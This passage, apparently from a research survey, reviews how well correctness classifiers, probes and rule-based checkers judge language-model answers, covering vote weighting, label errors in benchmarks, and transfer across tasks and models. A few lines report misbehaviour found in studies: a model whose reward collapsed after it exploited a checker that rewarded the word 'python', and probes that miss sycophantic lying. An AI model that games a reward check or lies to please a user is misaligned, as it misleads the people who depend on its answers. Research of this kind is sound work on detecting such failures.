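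Each AIME has 30 problems, so these gains equal 0.7 to 2.4 problems. Zhuang and colleagues averaged 64 runs, but every run drew from the same 256 traces per problem, so the averaging doesn't show how much the gain would vary on new problems.

Whether weighting the votes helps depends on the scorer. An outcome reward model with 7 billion parameters made the vote less accurate in four of the six tests. An untrained score based on token probabilities raised the vote's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, about a third of OTV's gain.

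The result also depends on which part of the trace the scores come from. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, averaging OTV's scores over the whole trace and keeping all the traces gave 75.9%, barely better than the majority vote. Averaging over the last 100 tokens gave 82.1%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that certainty late in a trace is the most useful for weighting votes.

OTV can also save tokens by stopping unpromising traces early. In one version, the program removes the lower-scoring half of the traces after every 300 tokens until one remains, which cuts the number of generated tokens by nearly 90%. Qwen3-4B solved 67.0% and 49.0% of the problems on the two tests this way, more than with a single answer but well below a majority vote among 128. A fairer comparison would be a vote among about a dozen complete traces, which would use a similar number of tokens.

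### Ranking answers by five features

Marina and colleagues developed RISC, which ranks the different answers to a question instead of scoring each trace separately. For each answer, it uses five features:

- the answer's length in characters
- its number of votes, divided by the number for the most common answer
- how far its meaning is from the average of all the sampled answers
- how closely the least typical step in each trace matches the rest of that trace
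- how often traces that reach the same answer pass through similar reasoning at similar points

A sentence-embedding model with 23 million parameters measures similarity of meaning, and gradient-boosted trees combine the features. The trees learn by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, and training gives the most weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

A majority vote can choose the wrong answer even when the model often gives the right one. Llama 3.1 8B gave 99 answers when asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, of which 47 were Stephen King and 42 were Dean Koontz, the actual author. King was also closer in meaning to the average answer, so two of RISC's five features favoured the wrong author. The ranker would have to rely on the other three to choose Koontz.

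The table gives RISC's percentage improvement over a majority vote with the same number of samples. HotpotQA, like PopQA, is a set of factual questions.

| Samples | PopQA | HotpotQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 99 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 |

These improvements are relative. Accuracy was only about 35% on the factual questions and 60% on MATH-500, so the gains are roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Even so, on PopQA, RISC did better with 18 samples than a majority vote did with 99.

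The team also tested RISC on Olmo 3 7B, another small open model. RISC outperformed the vote on HotpotQA and MATH-500 but not on PopQA, where few training questions had both right and wrong answers. The gain on MATH-500 was large because RISC learned to avoid responses that stopped partway through the working without giving a final answer. When the most common answer was wrong, such responses were often the reason.

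### When formatting does the work

Kirin tested how much of a probe's success at choosing answers comes from such clues. Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token, answered each logic puzzle four times with true, false or unknown. On the 39 test puzzles that received both correct and incorrect answers, a probe on the hidden states of the complete answers picked a correct one 34 times, compared with an average of 23.0 for random choice.

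But a selector that used no hidden states picked a right answer 35 times. It used only the answer's length, a length ratio, whether there was a final-answer line, and whether the model reached the token limit. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one attempt had no answer that a program could extract, and in 26 of those, avoiding such attempts guaranteed a right answer.

Kirin then removed this shortcut by sampling until every puzzle had four usable answers. On 32 mixed groups, the probe picked a right answer 27 times, the simple selector did so 24 times, and chance would give 20.7. The probe did better than chance, but its lead over the simple selector is uncertain, with a 95% interval of −6 to +25 percentage points. These tests did not include a majority vote.

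Kirin also tested whether a probe can tell right attempts from wrong ones before the model states an answer. Kirin trained a separate probe on the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet given an answer. Its within-question AUROC was 0.740, based on 73 pairs of right and wrong answers. DeBERTa, a text-reading model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens, reached 0.719. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the hidden states offered no clear advantage over the text.

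Both may have detected how early an attempt gave its final answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt gave its final answer earlier than the right one 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs where the wrong attempt answered earlier correctly, but only 52% of the others. On GSM8K, where right and wrong attempts hardly differed in timing, it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

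This early signal is largely redundant once agreement between samples is known. Kirin found that adding the 48-token probe did not measurably improve a classifier that decided which finished answers to accept using agreement, answer length, token probabilities and features of the question. The probe did contain some information that a vote lacks. Its AUROC was 0.69 among puzzle answers that every other usable sample agreed with, although that estimate rests on only 36 wrong answers out of 1,855.

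### Training on pairs of answers

A classifier trained on one answer at a time can do well just by recognising easy questions. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question removes this incentive. *HSRM* (2026), which describes a verifier based on hidden states, uses this loss for each pair:

loss = log(1 + e^−(s_right − s_wrong))

The loss is 0.31 if the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are swapped. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so raising the scores of every answer to an easy question doesn't reduce it. Training leaves out questions whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

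Yudin compared the two kinds of training and found that a classifier with a higher AUROC can be worse at choosing answers than a probe trained on pairs. The probe is linear and uses the average, spread and final value of the hidden states at eight layers, compressed into 6,144 numbers.

With four answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B, the pair-trained probe chose a correct answer for 56.4% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 51.3% for a majority vote. This closed 58% of the gap between the vote and a perfect selector. On MATH, the gain was 2.1 points with two answers per question and 0.6 with four, which is within the variation between training runs. The 2.1-point gain is a modest result, because two answers either agree or tie, so a vote between them does no better than a random choice.

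Yudin's result on TriviaQA is better than that of Xi and colleagues, whose probe only matched the vote there. Training on pairs may explain the difference, but Xi and colleagues also used different models and standardised the wording of answers before counting votes. Without standardisation, different spellings of the right answer can split the vote and make it easier to beat.

Pairwise training does not guarantee that a probe will select answers well. Kirin trained a ranking probe on candidate answers from public datasets, where many of the wrong answers were corrupted versions of right ones. In a small test on the looped model's own answers to 16 questions, such probes had AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.48, no better than guessing. Ranking alternatives for the same problem also did not help in the GPT-2 experiment by Wang and colleagues.

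### Choosing traces to train on

A classifier can also select reasoning traces for further training of the model that wrote them. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, for cases where questions are plentiful but answer keys are scarce. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solve 200 maths problems with known answers, and fine-tuned a copy of it to judge whether each solution was right. This classifier is a full language model, as large as the one it judges. The original model then solved 100,000 problems without answer keys, and the team kept the solutions that the classifier rated most likely to be right. They fine-tuned the original model on these solutions and the 200 labelled problems.

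| Training data for the solver | Traces added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 0 | 26.6% |
| The same, plus all traces | 100,000 | 25.6% |
| The same, plus traces judged right | 34,731 | 27.4% |
| The same, plus the most certain of those | 2,911 | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 0 | 30.6% |

With 200 labelled problems, the method came close to the result for 3,000. But the team also used 500 labelled validation problems to decide when to stop training and how strictly to filter. Counting those, the method used about a fifth as many labelled problems, not a fifteenth. The test set had 500 problems, so the 3.5-point gain over training on the 200 labelled problems alone is about 18 more problems solved. In a similar test with Llama 3 8B on questions about images, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 54.1%.

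Wrong traces that the classifier accepts become training examples. If the solver got about 25% of the 100,000 problems right, as it did on the test set, only about 25,000 traces were right. The classifier accepted 34,731, so at least 27% of those would have been wrong even if it accepted every right one. This helps explain why a small, strictly filtered set worked better than one twelve times larger.

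Strict filtering reduces the number of errors, but the remaining errors are probably still not random, which is their most harmful feature. The wrong traces that pass the filter are the ones the classifier scored highest, so training on them can reinforce mistakes it can't detect. If the classifier mainly detects easy questions, the selected traces will also come mostly from problems the model can already solve. Kato and colleagues warn that their method can spread wrong or biased reasoning, and recommend human checks in fields such as medicine and law.

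The selection rule can determine whether training helps. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and learn from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. One rule kept the 40% of pairs whose preferred response the verifier rated most likely to be right, which raised the share of preferred responses that were right from 52% to 87%. Another rule kept the pairs with the largest difference in score between the two responses, and the share fell to 47%. A large difference may only mean that one wrong response looks much worse than another. With equal amounts of training data, accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, rose by 10 points with the first rule and 4 with a random selection, but fell by 2 with the largest-difference rule.

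## Can they stand in for tests and answer keys?

A correctness classifier can't replace a test suite or an answer key, but it can help where neither exists or running them is slow. Tests and answer keys are sometimes wrong too. Simple matching rules reject from about a tenth to more than half of the right answers, depending on the kind of question, and test suites pass some wrong programs. Classifiers learn from the results of these checks, so they can also learn their errors.

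### What a passed check establishes

A match between a model's answer to the apple problem and the $7,000 in the key is evidence about that particular answer. It shows that the answer agrees with the key, but not that the key is right or the working is valid. A program that passes its unit tests may still fail on inputs they don't cover. A proof checker such as Lean gives the strongest guarantee, because it confirms that every step of a proof follows. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, which a person or a model first had to translate from ordinary mathematics.

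That translation can go wrong. In *Fyan* (2026), a misplaced summation delimiter made a formal statement false, but a model that compared the statement with the original text still accepted it. In one of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey in *Checking the Checkers*, a model translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right.

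A classifier's score is a statistical inference from past traces, made without comparing the answer with anything outside the model. A low score also doesn't indicate where the mistake is, whereas a failed test gives the programmer an input on which the program breaks.

### Right answers that fail the match

Rule-based checkers extract the final answer from a response, standardise the notation and compare the result with the key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to maths problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on a harder set. On general science questions, one of them accepted 47% of the right answers. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which used questions from many fields, a rule-based checker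 accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged right. Lists and answers in words caused the most problems.

Many of the differences that lead a checker to reject a correct answer are trivial. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects "f(x)=2x" because the key has spaces in it. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four checker set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures are not error rates for real answers. But two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the rewrites, so a correctness label can depend on a setting that few papers report.

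One of Xin's set-ups also accepted wrong answers, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. For example, it would accept 70,001 if the right answer were 70,000, although it would reject 7,001 if the right answer were 7,000.

Language models can handle varied answer formats better than rule-based checkers. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to decide whether a response matches the key. On maths questions, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, was 94.6% accurate, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. Over all question types, the figures were 96.9% and 65.9%. Math-Verify was not built for multiple-choice or verbal answers, but none of the rule-based tools in the study reached 80% overall. The advantage may be smaller in ordinary use, because the team had deliberately reformatted many of the test answers, much as in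 the training data. On maths questions from benchmarks not used in training, the lead was about four points.

However, a language model is more likely than a rule-based checker to accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some language-model judges approved a response containing only a colon. A sensible compromise is to use the model only on answers that the rules reject, as Grünefeld and colleagues did with GPT-5. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the share of right answers accepted rose by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still right.

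Sometimes the key or the question is wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues took 152 cases from three benchmarks where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, and had physicists re-examine them. The model was at fault in only four. The other 97% came from faulty keys, faulty questions or graders that missed equivalent answers, including one that gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The team looked only at failures, so that percentage doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. But as models improve, they make fewer real errors while the faults in keys, questions and graders remain, so a growing share of "wrong" labels are false.

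Matching also can't detect when a correct answer comes from invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models on 32 questions for which all of a baseline model's correct answers had come from invalid reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was invalid in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. The questions were chosen to provoke invalid reasoning, so the rates should be lower on questions in general. A classifier trained on whether final answers are correct learns to give such reasoning high scores.

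### Tests that pass wrong programs

The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on the test suite. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that LeetCode's official judge, which runs a much fuller set of tests, rejected only 4 of 216 repaired programs that had passed the benchmark's own tests. The rate seems to be higher on SWE-bench, where models fix real issues in open-source software. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11% of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests are incorrect.

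The software's maintainers apply a stricter standard. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written fixes that their projects had accepted. Some of their objections were about style, so the share they rejected is not the tests' error rate.

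Adding tests catches more wrong programs but can also reject correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra tests cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. On 134 of 257 problems, the new tests also rejected some programs that were supposed to be correct.

Tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function, get_annotation, that the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

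OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI-assisted reviewers found tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix in 4.1% of tasks, and software engineers found them in 9.4%. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an estimate by Datacurve that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept 8.5% of wrong solutions and reject 24% of right ones. Datacurve offers a rival benchmark and used a language model to decide which solutions were right.

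### How label errors reach the classifier

Errors in the test labels make a classifier look worse than it is. Suppose its true accuracy is a, and random errors flip a fraction e of the labels. Its measured accuracy is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers correct predictions with correct labels, and the second covers wrong predictions that match a wrong label. If a is 0.90 and e is 0.05, the measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. With the same e, a perfect classifier would have a measured accuracy of 0.95.

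A checker's mistakes can lower a classifier's measured AUROC much more when wrong answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 1,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checker rejects all the wrong ones and a random 5% of the right ones. Of the 195 answers labelled wrong, 95 are actually right. A perfect classifier would rank the 100 real errors below everything else, but the other 95 would be mixed in with the remaining right answers. Its measured AUROC would be about 0.76, although only about 5% of the labels are wrong.

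Random errors in the training data are less serious than systematic ones, because they tend to cancel out over many examples. For example, if a checker rejects every answer that ends with a full stop, a probe on the last few tokens can learn that a final full stop means "wrong". The test labels contain the same mistake, so learning it would raise the probe's measured accuracy. Rechecking a sample of test labels by hand, or with a different checker, would reveal the problem.

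There is some evidence that trained scorers learn errors in benchmark labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to find wrong labels in existing benchmarks. One leading reward model agreed with these wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. The model may have seen the benchmark's labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

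The same contrast between random and systematic errors appears in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But when a checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", accuracy on a set of arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Although a classifier can't collapse in quite this way, because it doesn't write the answers it scores, it can still learn the same false rule.

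### Judging code without running it

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tests how far a probe can replace running the code. The probe, OPENIA, is a small neural network that takes as input the hidden state at the last token of a model's response. Five open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters wrote ten programs for each task in three benchmarks, and the benchmarks' own tests determined which programs were labelled correct.

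The table gives the range of accuracies across the five models. For new tasks, Bui and colleagues trained and tested the probe on different tasks from the same benchmark. For a new benchmark, they trained it on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, both collections of short Python problems. The last column covers code that has to fit into an existing project. The first row is calculated from the numbers of right and wrong programs, assuming the new tasks came from MBPP.

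| Method | New tasks | New benchmark | Existing projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 0.57–0.64 | 0.53–0.79 | 0.75–0.88 |
| The model judging its own code | 0.38–0.68 | 0.27–0.61 | 0.19–0.74 |
| Classifier on the code's text (CodeT5+) | 0.66–0.70 | 0.47–0.66 | 0.72–0.86 |
| OPENIA | 0.73–0.79 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.75–0.86 |
| o4-mini as judge | 0.75–0.86 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.70–0.87 |

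On new tasks, OPENIA was clearly better than the text classifier and nearly as good as o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model that was given no labelled examples. On the new benchmark, HumanEval, o4-mini was far better, but it may have seen the solutions in training because HumanEval dates from 2021. On existing projects, OPENIA's accuracy came mostly from the fact that 75% to 88% of the programs failed. Calling every program wrong would have scored about the same, though the paper describes these results as impressive. Many of Fang and colleagues' thought-tree results had the same weakness.

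OPENIA was worst at detecting programs that fail by reading past the end of a list, although there were only 19 such programs. Bui and colleagues suggest that this is because these failures depend on the input, and running a program can reveal failures of that kind. They also acknowledge that some wrong programs may have passed weak tests and so been labelled correct.

The probe's main advantage is speed. It takes 0.6 milliseconds per program and trains in about a minute, although preparing the training data took about 86 hours on one GPU.

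### Where a classifier adds something

Classifiers are most clearly useful for questions without an answer key, where the alternatives are output checks that don't need one. When tests are slow, using a classifier to choose which programs to test first can also save time. When Bui and colleagues kept only the highest-scored of several programs, the share of tasks solved rose by one to six percentage points. A classifier can also make a prediction partway through a trace, as in Zhang and colleagues' early-stopping experiment, or before the trace starts, as in Di Cicco's, whereas tests and answer keys need an answer to check.

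A fourth possible use is to find errors in the reference check. If the classifier with 90% accuracy scored 1,000 answers, 50 of which had randomly flipped labels, it would disagree with 45 of the wrong labels and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Rechecking those 140 answers would find nine tenths of the label errors with about a seventh of the work of rechecking all 1,000. This works only if the classifier was not trained on the labels it is checking.

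People have looked for wrong labels mainly by comparing the answer key with the answers of full language models, and most disagreements turn out to be the models' mistakes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. A language model with access to sources checked 998 of these questions and found that the key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. *Physics* (2025) checked 122 problems on which two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and confirmed only six errors in the key.

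These screens can still find errors that people have missed. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), statistical flagging helped an expert find 16 invalid questions that remained after an earlier revision. But *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points out that an error stays hidden if every model's answer matches the faulty key.

None of these screens used a small trained classifier. Such a classifier might do worse than a group of language models, because a classifier trained on faulty labels tends to reproduce any systematic error it has learned. It might be more useful for programs that have passed only limited tests, where a low score would suggest which programs need more testing. The extra tests would still have to determine whether a program was wrong.

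## Do they still work on new tasks, harder problems and other models?

Correctness classifiers usually work on new questions from the benchmark they were trained on, and often on harder questions of the same kind. They often fail on other subjects, where some do worse than guessing. An ordinary probe doesn't work at all on a different language model, but a classifier that uses only the text can at least run on one.

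### New and harder questions

Almost every result so far comes from new questions in the same benchmark used for training. A cutoff chosen on one part of a benchmark also tends to work on the rest. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that lets a model give up partway through its reasoning. They set cutoffs so that the model would give up on a chosen share of problems. On new problems, the actual share differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

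Their probe is a small neural network that takes the last layer's hidden state at each token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below the cutoff, the model stops. The team trained the probe on GSM8K and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, then did the reverse. OlympiadBench is much harder. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of its problems, compared with 87% of those in GSM8K.

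When a probe trained on OlympiadBench was used to decide which 90% of OlympiadBench problems Phi-3 should leave unanswered, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench. Performance dropped slightly more when the probe was trained on OlympiadBench and tested on GSM8K, but the transferred probes still beat every alternative in both directions, for both Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The transferred probes may only detect which problems are hard, but that is still useful for deciding when a model should not answer.

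Other probes lost more when transferred, and they differed in which direction worked better. LiLaVe transferred better from GSM8K to the harder MATH than the other way round, while the opposite was true of Gulati and Wunder's probes. So neither easy nor hard problems are reliably better for training. The thought-tree classifier, trained on single programs, also gave mixed results on chains of two and three programs.

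### Another subject

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested transfer between subjects most directly. They trained linear probes on models' own answers to seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred fairly well among three general-knowledge sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). For most other pairs of sets, a probe trained on one and tested on the other did much worse than a probe trained on the tested set.

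To find out why, the team compared the directions the probes had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs and above 0.7 for the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair. The paper calls the low values near-orthogonal, which is too strong, since a similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. These hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Some of the probes may therefore have a good deal in common, but not enough to transfer. Similarity also explained only about a third of the variation in how well the probes transferred.

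Training on several tasks helped only when they included the test task. A probe trained on the other six tasks did substantially worse than a specialist trained only on the test task, and so did a classifier with 16 small networks and a way to choose among them. A probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the specialists. Results for Circuit-based Reasoning Verification were similar when its developers pooled their three tasks.

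Azizian and colleagues also tried to protect users from the loss of accuracy. They used six tasks to set a cutoff meant to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers, then applied it to the seventh. The standard technique, conformal prediction, chooses the cutoff from the scores of labelled wrong answers. A multi-task version adds a margin for differences between tasks.

| Cutoff | Wrong answers accepted, on average | Level exceeded in the worst fifth of cases | Right answers accepted |
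|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task version | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The multi-task version mostly kept errors below the limit, but it rejected three quarters of the right answers because it was poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Transfer also depends on the language model. Kazei moved probes among three sets of factual questions without retraining. The probes for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome, while those for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. These probes predict success before the model answers, so they may carry over information about which questions the model can answer.

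### Probes that judge given statements

Many studies of transfer feed a model statements or answers from a dataset instead of using text the model wrote. A wrong answer from a dataset may be one the model would never give, so a probe can succeed by detecting that the text is unexpected. Errors in a model's own traces, however, were probable enough for the model to generate them. These studies can therefore show whether hidden states contain a general signal of truth, but not how well a classifier would work on reasoning traces.

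In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on new TruthfulQA questions. On HaluEval, a collection of accurate and made-up answers, the same probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Probes trained on HaluEval scored 0.99, so the hidden states contained information about whether those answers were accurate. The directions learned from the two datasets were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.08.

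#### What a score below 0.5 means

An AUROC of 0.18 means that, given one right and one wrong answer at random, the probe scores the wrong one higher 82% of the time, which is worse than chance. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.82, but the user would need labelled answers from the new task to know to reverse them. Even 20 right and 20 wrong answers would be enough to notice a problem this large, because a probe with random scores would almost never get an AUROC as low as 0.18 on them.

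Such reversals also occur with other datasets. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that use the activity of individual neurons to detect made-up answers. Across five models, the classifiers averaged 0.563 on subjects they weren't trained on, and scored below 0.5 for some pairs of subjects. They did better between law and science, scoring about 0.7 in each direction.

A low score can also result from how researchers define the labels. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told a model to play a dishonest person and labelled true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as one would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

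#### Training on several datasets

Cho and colleagues improved transfer to a fourth dataset by training on three others at once. The table gives AUROCs averaged over science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA alone | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, three sizes | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
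| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

These are large gains for every model except GPT-2, and the test dataset was never in the training data. But the averages leave out HaluEval, where transfer had failed worst, so we can't tell from them whether joint training would have prevented that failure. The extra datasets may also have helped because one of them resembled the test dataset, rather than because three datasets are more varied than one. Azizian and colleagues saw no comparable benefit from six datasets, though they used models' own answers and more dissimilar tasks.

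Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but mostly failed to detect sycophantic lying (AUROCs of about 0.55), in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on every kind, including the sycophantic answers, did well on all of them. One probe can therefore cover many kinds of falsehood, but it may not detect a kind missing from its training.

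The team found that a modified cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary version. However, calculating it requires a probe trained on the new task, and therefore labels for that task. Anyone who has those labels can measure the old probe's accuracy directly, so the similarity is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

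#### Harder statements

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made statements harder while keeping the subject the same. The simplest statements named the country a city is in. Harder ones combined two such facts or counted how many cities in a list were in a given country. Other statements were equations with one, two or three operations. Generalisation got much worse as statements required more steps, even though the counting tasks drew on the same knowledge of cities.

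Results also depended on which layer the probe read. Probes could first detect truth in early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in later layers for arithmetic and for counting over long lists. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the simplest statements was almost perfect on similar ones, but its AUROC was near zero on statements containing "not". It had probably learned whether the city and country in a statement belonged together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to which layer's probe will work on new kinds of statements.

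### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether a classifier works on a new task seems to depend less on a shared subject or dataset than on whether it has to detect the same kind of error. Probes trained on misconceptions tended to rank HaluEval's wrong answers above its right ones. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead trained probes on RAGTruth, a collection of responses that may contain claims their source documents don't support, and got AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question answering. The same probes scored only 0.64 to 0.70 on HaluEval's summaries, although RAGTruth includes summaries.

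The most useful features can also differ completely between tasks. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked a probe's score through each trace and used its movements to predict maths errors and harmful responses. Fluctuating scores predicted maths errors, while the level at which the score settled predicted harmful responses. None of the ten most important features for one task were in the top ten for the other.

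GSM8K and OlympiadBench differ in difficulty, but both require a chain of calculations, and a model can make similar mistakes on each. On factual questions, a probe instead picks up whether the model remembers something. This difference would explain why directions learned from trivia failed to predict success on GSM8K even before the model began its answer. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by varying only the kind of error.

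### Text features in maths, science and code

Features of the text don't solve the problem of changing subjects. Chi (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Not in the Text*, applied one family of features to maths, science and code written by an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They included how often the model reflected on its work, how much each passage continued or departed from earlier ones, and summaries of token probabilities, along with a small summary of internal activations. The full preprint is *Cross-Domain Limits of Hand-Crafted CoT-Surface Features* (2026), and Chi's project page, *Cross-Domain Behavior of CoT Surface Features*, gives these results:

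| Subject | AUROC on complete traces | Change in accuracy from choosing the best of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.982 | +10.0 points |
| Science | 0.841 | +8.0 points |
| Code | 0.407 | −0.6 points |

Chi kept all the answers to a problem in the same part of the data. The gains from selection suggest that the maths and science features reflect more than how easy a question is.

For code, Chi tried 83 features, small neural networks, pre-training on 42,000 unlabelled traces and a judge built for code, but none gave a reliable verifier. Chi argues that frequent reflection in maths can show that the model is failing to settle on an answer, while whether a program runs correctly has less to do with how the reasoning reads. The result applies to this family of features and one model, so hidden states, for example, might still work. Di Cicco used them to predict success on programming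 tasks before the model wrote anything, though perhaps by detecting which tasks were hard.

Text features also predict correctness less well on medical questions. In *CoRA* (2026), many of the AUROCs for surface features of the wording were between 0.50 and 0.60 on medical and general science questions, and the highest were on maths. The AUROC also depends on how the model was trained. On maths questions, it was 0.592 for Qwen2.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.741 after training that aligned the model's confidence with its reasoning. A text classifier can therefore still run on an updated model but be less accurate, because the model now writes differently.

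### Another model

The format of hidden states varies between models. Those of Llama 3.1 8B contain 4,096 numbers and those of Qwen3-4B contain 2,560, so a probe trained on one model can't take the other's hidden states as input. Having the same length doesn't help much, because separately trained models arrange their information differently.

A probe trained on one model can fail on another because the two models may represent the same information differently. Suppose one model represents a right answer as (2, 0), and another represents it as (0, 2) because all its hidden states are rotated by 90 degrees. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have hidden states of the same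 length and the same number of layers. The probes did no better than guessing. Cho and colleagues got similar results when moving probes between GPT-2 and Qwen2 7B, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.48.

#### Distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid this problem by describing each hidden state by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. In the two-number case, suppose the first model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the rotated model represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). In both models, the answer's hidden state is at 0 degrees to the first anchor and 90 degrees to the second, so a probe that uses these angles gives the same result.

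For maths, they used 300 problems from MATH as anchors. They joined the hidden states of all layers into one long vector for each example and calculated

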